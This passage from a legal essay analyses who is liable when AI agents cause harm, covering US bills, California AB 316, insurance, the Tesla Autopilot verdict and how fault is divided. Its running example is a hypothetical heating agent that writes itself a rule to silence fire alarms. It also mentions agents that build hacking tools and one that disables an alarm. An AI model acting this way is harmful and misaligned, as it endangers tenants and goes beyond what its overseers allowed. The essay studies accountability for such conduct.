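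Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the hacking law to cover two groups, with a different test for each, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report:

- *Operators* would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- *Developers* would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

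Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Roll Call instead describes the plan as covering "reckless design" by companies and "reckless deployment" by users. Recklessness is harder to prove, because a developer can fail to take reasonable precautions without being reckless. On either description, the bill requires fault and covers only hacking, so it is much narrower than Hawley's slogan.

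Suppose an agent cannot hack anything when it is released, but writes itself a hacking tool four months later. Under the test in the Taiwanese report, the developer could be liable if published incidents should have led it to expect this. An operator who never looked at the agent's tools would probably not be liable, because the test requires operators to have actual knowledge. Congress could also cover operators who should have known, though imprisoning a hobbyist for failing to read a file would be harsh.

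On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. A developer therefore could not defend itself by showing that it had tested everything a reasonable company would test. Of the two bills, only this one could help someone injured by an agent whose designer had been careful. It would also apply Shavell's argument to developers in general, whether or not a particular agent was abnormally dangerous.

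Neither proposal had become law by early December. Trahan's release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls her text a "discussion draft", meaning she published it for comment before formally introducing a bill. Hawley's release says the senators "announced" their proposal, though Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing legislation that includes company liability. President Trump could veto that legislation.

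A separate Senate draft from September could also affect these claims. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Most American tort law is state law, so injured people could have fewer claims than they do now if Congress wrote the override too broadly.

### Defendants who cannot pay

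Strict liability has little effect on people with few assets. Suppose a hobbyist with $20,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 injury. A $180 precaution would cut the chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm by $1,600. But the hobbyist can lose only $20,000, so under strict liability the precaution saves them just $160, and they skip it. Under negligence they might take it, because reasonable care would free them from an expected liability of $200. Strict liability can therefore make a poor defendant less careful than negligence would. A large company can deliberately create the same problem by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

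Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, as it is for cars. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, without making them wait until fault is settled, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer may limit its cover if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical for safety.

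In 2020 the European Parliament proposed something similar for high-risk AI, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators. "Operator" included anyone who continuously defined the technology's features and supplied data and essential support. This definition would suit a learning agent because it covers both the deployer and a designer who keeps shaping the agent after release. The European Commission instead proposed fault-based liability, and later withdrew its proposal.

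Compulsory insurance only works if insurers are willing to sell it, and many are wary. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose policy contains one may have no cover for what its agent writes, even if the policy would cover the same text written by an employee. Some specialist insurers now sell AI cover separately. One policy launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025 pays if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it, which is roughly the risk created by an agent that learns.

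An insurer normally sets a premium by looking at past claims, but those say little about an agent that has since changed its rules. Suppose it thinks a heating agent has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $200,000 injury. The expected claims are $200. If there is also one chance in ten that the agent will learn something that raises the risk to 2%, they become

$$0.9 \times \$200 + 0.1 \times \$4{,}000 = \$580.$$

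About two thirds of this is the cost of what the agent might learn. The insurer cannot predict what the agent will learn, but it can base its price on the limits placed on that learning. If an alarm that the agent cannot alter would remove most of the extra $380, the insurer can offer a large discount for installing one. It could also sell cover a month at a time, require the owner to report any new tool, or refuse to pay if someone deleted the logs.

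Accidents that happen together are harder to insure. If the delivery company's robots fail independently, the insurer should expect two claims a year, and more than six only about once in 200 years. It can therefore manage with reserves of about $1.2 million. But if all the robots share updates, there might be one chance in 500 each year that a bad update makes every robot injure someone. The average is still two claims a year, but the insurer would owe $200 million in the year of a bad update. Popular language models create this problem on a much larger scale, because thousands of businesses with separate policies may depend on the same one.

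Governments have sometimes intervened where private insurers would not cover the whole risk. In 1957 the US Congress required nuclear operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. This made nuclear power insurable, but it also meant that operators would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. A similar cap for AI companies would undo much of what Weil wants to achieve.

### Suing the agent, or a fund

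Some people have proposed making the agent itself a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for the damage they did. The law can already treat companies and ships as defendants without deciding whether they have minds. But an agent usually owns nothing, so its victims would recover nothing unless somebody gave it money or insurance. If the law required someone to provide that money or insurance, it could make that person liable instead. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant objected in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use such a status to shield themselves from the consequences of what their machines did.

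If an agent owes a debt, then copies itself five times and each copy rewrites its instructions, it is unclear which of them owes the debt. The owner might also wipe the agent that owes it and start again.

A compensation fund is more practical. New Zealand's accident scheme pays for personal injuries regardless of who was at fault, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation. A fund for agents could help people like Scott Shambaugh, who was attacked by an agent whose operator was anonymous, if it also covered harm to reputation. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau similarly uses money from motor insurers to compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

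The main objection to a fund is that it can weaken the incentive to be careful. If every agent builder pays the same levy, a builder that locks the alarm subsidises one that doesn't. The fund could charge more for agents with dangerous access or a bad record, but it would then have to assess them much as an insurer does. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research into combining approaches to liability. A sensible combination would keep the fund for victims who cannot identify a defendant or whose defendant cannot pay, and let the fund recover the money from any designer or deployer it later traces.

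## The defence that the agent acted alone, and how liability is divided

A designer who is sued, whether by a victim or by a compensation fund, may answer that its agent did the harm by itself. The heating company's version of this defence would be:

1. The agent contained no rule for silencing alarms when the company sold it.
2. In June the agent wrote itself such a rule, and no person told it to.
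3. A new and independent cause breaks the chain between a defendant's conduct and a later harm.
4. So the agent's rule caused the tenant's burns, and the company's conduct did not.

The first two steps may well be true. The third is roughly the law, but it applies only to some kinds of later event.

### When a later event breaks the chain

American lawyers call an event that breaks the chain of causation a *superseding cause*. Most accidents have several causes, and many that follow the defendant's carelessness do not excuse it. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a two-horse van unattended in a busy London street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was injured while stopping them. The van's owner was liable because the risk that something would startle the horses was what made it careless to leave them alone in a crowded street.

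A deliberate crime is more likely to break the chain of causation, but not if the defendant should have guarded against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took some jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. The same reasoning would help the tenant of flat 12, because the heating agent disclosed in an email that the flat was empty. If the company had a duty to keep tenants' routines from strangers, it could hardly avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

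The defence is hard to establish. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant has to prove four things about a third party: that the third party acted after the defendant did, that a reasonable person would find the act highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's conduct made likely. The heating company could prove that the agent wrote its rule after the sale, but it would struggle to prove the other three, for the same reasons that make the burns foreseeable.

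The agent is also not a third party in the legal sense. A deliberate human act can break the chain of causation partly because the victim can then hold that person responsible. An agent has no legal duties and usually no money, so if its act broke the chain, the tenant might have nobody to sue. Natural events can also break the chain, but usually only when they are extraordinary, such as a freak flood. The agent's new rule is more like the bolting of the horses than a flood, because the company has no influence over floods but chose to let the agent rewrite its rules and chose the feedback it would learn from.

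The defence still has some uses. The company should not have to pay for the bee stings, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, though the same would be true of a frozen agent. The company might also escape liability if a person interfered. For example, if the landlord removed a lock on the alarm after clear warnings, the landlord's act would be the superseding cause. If a hacker hid an instruction in an email that the agent read, the company would have to show that it had no reason to guard against such attacks, which would be difficult in 2026.

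### What California's AB 316 bars

California has barred the defence by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section has three parts.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can infer from its inputs how to generate outputs that affect physical or virtual surroundings. Learning after release is not part of the definition, so it covers agents whether or not they keep learning. A simple thermostat probably falls outside it, because it infers nothing.

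Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule covers model developers, agent builders, deployers and users, with no exception for hobbyists. It applies to any kind of harm, including harm to reputation. It may not cover a shop that only resells an agent, but such a shop would rarely need this defence.

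The subsection does not create a new claim. The tenant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong.

Subsection (c) preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other "person or entity". The original bill lacked this subsection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude any evidence about the AI that bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, reports that the Senate's amendments ended the opposition.

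The table shows how the act would probably apply to some arguments the heating company might make.

| Argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote the rule by itself, so the company did not cause the burns | No |
| The boiler would have burst before anyone could answer the alarm | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that heating software would lead to bee stings | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
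| The landlord removed the lock on the alarm | Yes, as evidence of another person's fault |
| The agent was 40% at fault | Probably not, since an agent is not a legal person or entity |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would write this rule | Unclear |

The last argument, that the company could not have foreseen the rule, is the hardest to classify, because evidence for it will also be evidence that the agent wrote the rule unprompted. A court could sensibly let the company use this evidence to show what a reasonable designer would have expected, while telling the jury that the agent's autonomy is not in itself an excuse. The argument would rarely succeed, because foreseeability requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen the particular rule.

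The act therefore probably changes few results. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Its main example was Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. The Children's Advocacy Institute expects the act to save courts time by preventing motions and appeals, but it may save less because defendants can present much of the same evidence under subsection (c).

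Courts have had less than a year to apply the act. Anita Srinivasan discusses its wording in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* but cites no ruling under the act.

Andrew Ferguson has taken a similar position as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that treats agents like people, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He compared an agent to a tool. Nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when it does what someone tells it to, he said, as quoted by Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

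These remarks show how the FTC may use its powers, but they do not bind a court hearing the tenant's claim. The comparison also fits an agent that follows instructions better than one that learns, since nobody told the heating agent to silence the alarm. Ferguson's conclusion still seems right, because people decided to give the agent access to the alarm and to let it learn.

### Dividing the loss

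If the agent bears none of the liability, the people and companies around it have to share that liability. American juries usually assign each party at fault a percentage of the responsibility. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, they should consider how each party's conduct created the risk, what that party knew about the risk, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm.

Suppose the tenant's injuries amount to $1,000,000. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the designer, which left the alarm within the agent's reach. It puts 30% on the deployer, a building management company that never read the agent's skills, and 20% on the user, a self-employed caretaker who noticed that the alarm had gone quiet and told nobody. If the model developer and the agent builder were separate companies, the jury could divide the designer's 50% between them. The builder would probably get most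 of it, since it controlled what the agent could reach, but the developer might get some if it knew its model tended to lose safeguards and did not warn the builder.

The deployer then turns out to be insolvent and pays nothing. How much the tenant recovers depends on the rule the state has adopted.

| Rule | Tenant recovers | Designer finally pays | User finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $700,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
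| Joint liability | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Joint liability, with the missing share divided in proportion to fault | $1,000,000 | $714,286 | $285,714 |

Under joint liability, the tenant can collect the whole $1,000,000 from the designer. The designer can then recover $200,000 from the user, but must cover the insolvent deployer's $300,000 share unless the law divides it between the designer and the user.

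A good reason for joint liability is that it makes the careless parties, rather than the injured one, bear the risk that one of them is insolvent. But if the designer were insolvent too, the caretaker could owe the full $1,000,000 despite having only 20% of the fault. Many American states have limited joint liability for this reason, while England has mostly kept it. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for their own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the tenant's loss were economic, the tenant would recover all of that and 70% of the other $400,000, for a total of $880,000.

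Under these rules, it also matters whether a jury can assign fault to the agent. Suppose a jury gave the agent 40% and divided the other 60% among the defendants in the same proportions as before. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the tenant would recover at most $600,000 if every defendant were solvent, and $420,000 if the deployer were insolvent. The defence that the agent acted alone would fail as a complete defence but still greatly reduce the tenant's compensation.

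Contracts can change who finally pays. The designer's terms might cap what it owes the deployer at a year's fees and require the deployer to *indemnify* the designer, meaning to repay what the designer has to pay other people. The tenant never agreed to these terms, so can still sue the designer. The designer could then claim the money from the deployer, even though the jury thought the designer more at fault. Courts often read an indemnity clause narrowly when it would make one party pay for another's negligence. In this example, the deployer has no money, so the designer would recover nothing under the indemnity anyway.

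AB 316 does not mention indemnities, so a company that is barred from blaming its agent may still be able to make its customers cover the damages. This is worrying when the customer cannot prevent the accident. A landlord, for example, cannot redesign an agent that writes dangerous rules, and if the landlord has to pay for the harm, the designer has less reason to redesign it. The EU's new product liability directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. But if a small company's software is a component of the product, the manufacturer may agree not to reclaim the compensation from that company.

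### The division in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a jury divided fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which made the car's automated driving system, and returned a $243 million verdict against the company. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

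The jury awarded $129 million in compensation. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, $70 million was for Angulo, $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother and $24 million for her father. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. As Reuters (2025) reported, Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million, and McGee did not have to pay his share because he was not a defendant. The victims had already settled with him. Tesla did not have to cover the remaining $86.4 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

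Tesla's argument was much like the defence that an agent acted alone, except that it blamed a human. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the driver, McGee, was the sole cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, monitored their attention better, designed the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane, and given better warnings.

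The trial court rejected Tesla's argument twice. Before the trial, it issued a 70-page opinion that let the victims' most important design claims go to a jury (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

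The case then went to a federal appeals court. ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, as Tesla wants, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. A smaller share of the fault would then also reduce the punitive damages.

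Tesla trained Autopilot itself and sent it to cars as updates, so McGee's car was not rewriting its own rules on the road. The case still matters for agents that do. If a driver with his foot on the accelerator did not break the causal chain between Tesla's design and the crash, a rule that an agent wrote by a process its designer chose should be even less likely to break it. But a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and the appeals court may disagree. The jury's reasons are also uncertain. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, attributes much of the punitive award to evidence about Tesla's marketing.

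### Proving which rule the agent held

The Tesla case also shows that evidence can be difficult to get even when a system does not learn. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that, moments after the crash, the car uploaded to Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the victims for years that it did not have the data. In October 2024 a hacker working for the victims found the car's copy within minutes. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers.

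Both sides' arguments depended on the record, which the jury nearly did not see. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, distances a car covers in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla argued that he could have reacted if he had been watching the road.

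With a learning agent, the tenant also has to find out what rule the agent was following at the time and where it came from. If the agent wrote the alarm skill after a series of complaints, the designer's choice of feedback is probably to blame. If the landlord downloaded the skill from a stranger's website, he may be more at fault. The skill might also have come from a company update or another agent's notes. A dated version history could show where the skill came from, which might not be clear from its text alone.

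The tenant then has to show that the rule made a difference. If someone saved the agent's files, engineers can replay the day's sensor readings many times, with the rule and without it. Let $p_1$ be the proportion of runs in which the agent silences the alarm with the rule, and $p_0$ the proportion without it. If the replays are realistic and the rule never makes the agent *less* likely to silence the alarm, the probability that the rule was necessary for what happened is

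$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the agent silences the alarm in 90% of runs with the rule and 3% without it, the probability that the rule caused the silencing is about 97%, which is easily enough for a civil claim. If the figures are 60% and 45%, the probability is only 25%. The agent would then probably have silenced the alarm anyway, and the tenant should look for a cause in the agent's original design.

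None of this is possible if the records are gone. If a party to a lawsuit loses electronic evidence it should have kept because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be replaced, an American federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. In the Tesla case, Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent but made the company repay what the victims had spent on recovering the data.

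That rule does little about a designer that never kept logs, because there are no logs to destroy. The English case *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) offers a better model. A sailor's widow claimed that noise on his employer's ships had damaged his hearing. The employer had a duty to measure the noise and had not done so. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove, judges should treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically.

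Applied to agents, this would mean that a company that lets its agent rewrite its rules and keeps no history should usually lose any dispute about what those rules were. The inference should cover only what the missing log would have shown. If the log would have recorded the agent's rules, its absence is no evidence that the tenant's injuries were worse than they appear. Courts should also be less severe with a hobbyist who did not know that the agent was overwriting its files than with the company that designed it to do so. (For manufacturers, the EU's presumptions of defect and causation will sometimes produce a similar result.)

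Ferguson has also emphasised records, saying that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan thinks this in practice sets a federal standard requiring companies to keep permanent logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. That overstates the effect of a speech, though a company under FTC investigation would be better off with such logs.

### Harm from several agents

Proof is even harder when several agents contribute to a harm. Suppose the landlord's heating agent, seeking a repair, asks a repair company's agent to "close the open alarm ticket". The repair company's agent forwards this routine request to an agent run by the boiler's manufacturer. The manufacturer's agent follows the wording literally and closes the ticket by switching off the alarm. No person chose this combination of agents, and each company's log shows only part of what happened.

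Srinivasan argues that existing law fits such cases badly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chooses its components in advance, but here one agent chose another while working. The rules on employers require that someone authorised the act. The rules on joint wrongdoers could apply, but the tenant would have to show what each company's agent contributed, and most systems do not record messages between agents.

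AB 316 also does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' systems interact, as Srinivasan points out. The law's wording suggests that each company loses the defence for AI that it developed, modified or used. But the heating company could argue that it never "used" the manufacturer's agent, because its own agent contacted that agent through another company's. It could also blame the manufacturer under subsection (c), which allows evidence of another company's fault. A court should be wary of the first argument, because a company that lets its agent recruit other agents has in practice decided to use them.

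American courts have sometimes helped victims who cannot show which of several careless people hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, but California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could show that the pellet was not his. The same rule would help the tenant if the repair company and the manufacturer had both been careless and neither had kept a log. In Farrar (2026), *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a different kind of case, in which one agent divides a task among thousands of others. The rule would help much less there, because most of the companies behind those agents may have done nothing wrong, and it would be unfair to make each of them disprove its involvement.

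Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, so that the log leads to a company that someone can sue. Legislators would then choose how to divide liability. One of Srinivasan's options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible, unless that developer can show otherwise.

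That presumption seems sensible for the first claim, because the tenant would have one obvious defendant, the heating company, which could have limited which agents its own agent could recruit. But the presumption should not decide who finally pays. If the log showed that the manufacturer's agent switched off a safety alarm without asking anyone to confirm, the heating company should be able to recover much of the money from the manufacturer. Without a log, the heating company would bear the cost itself, which would give it a strong reason to deal only with agents that keep one.
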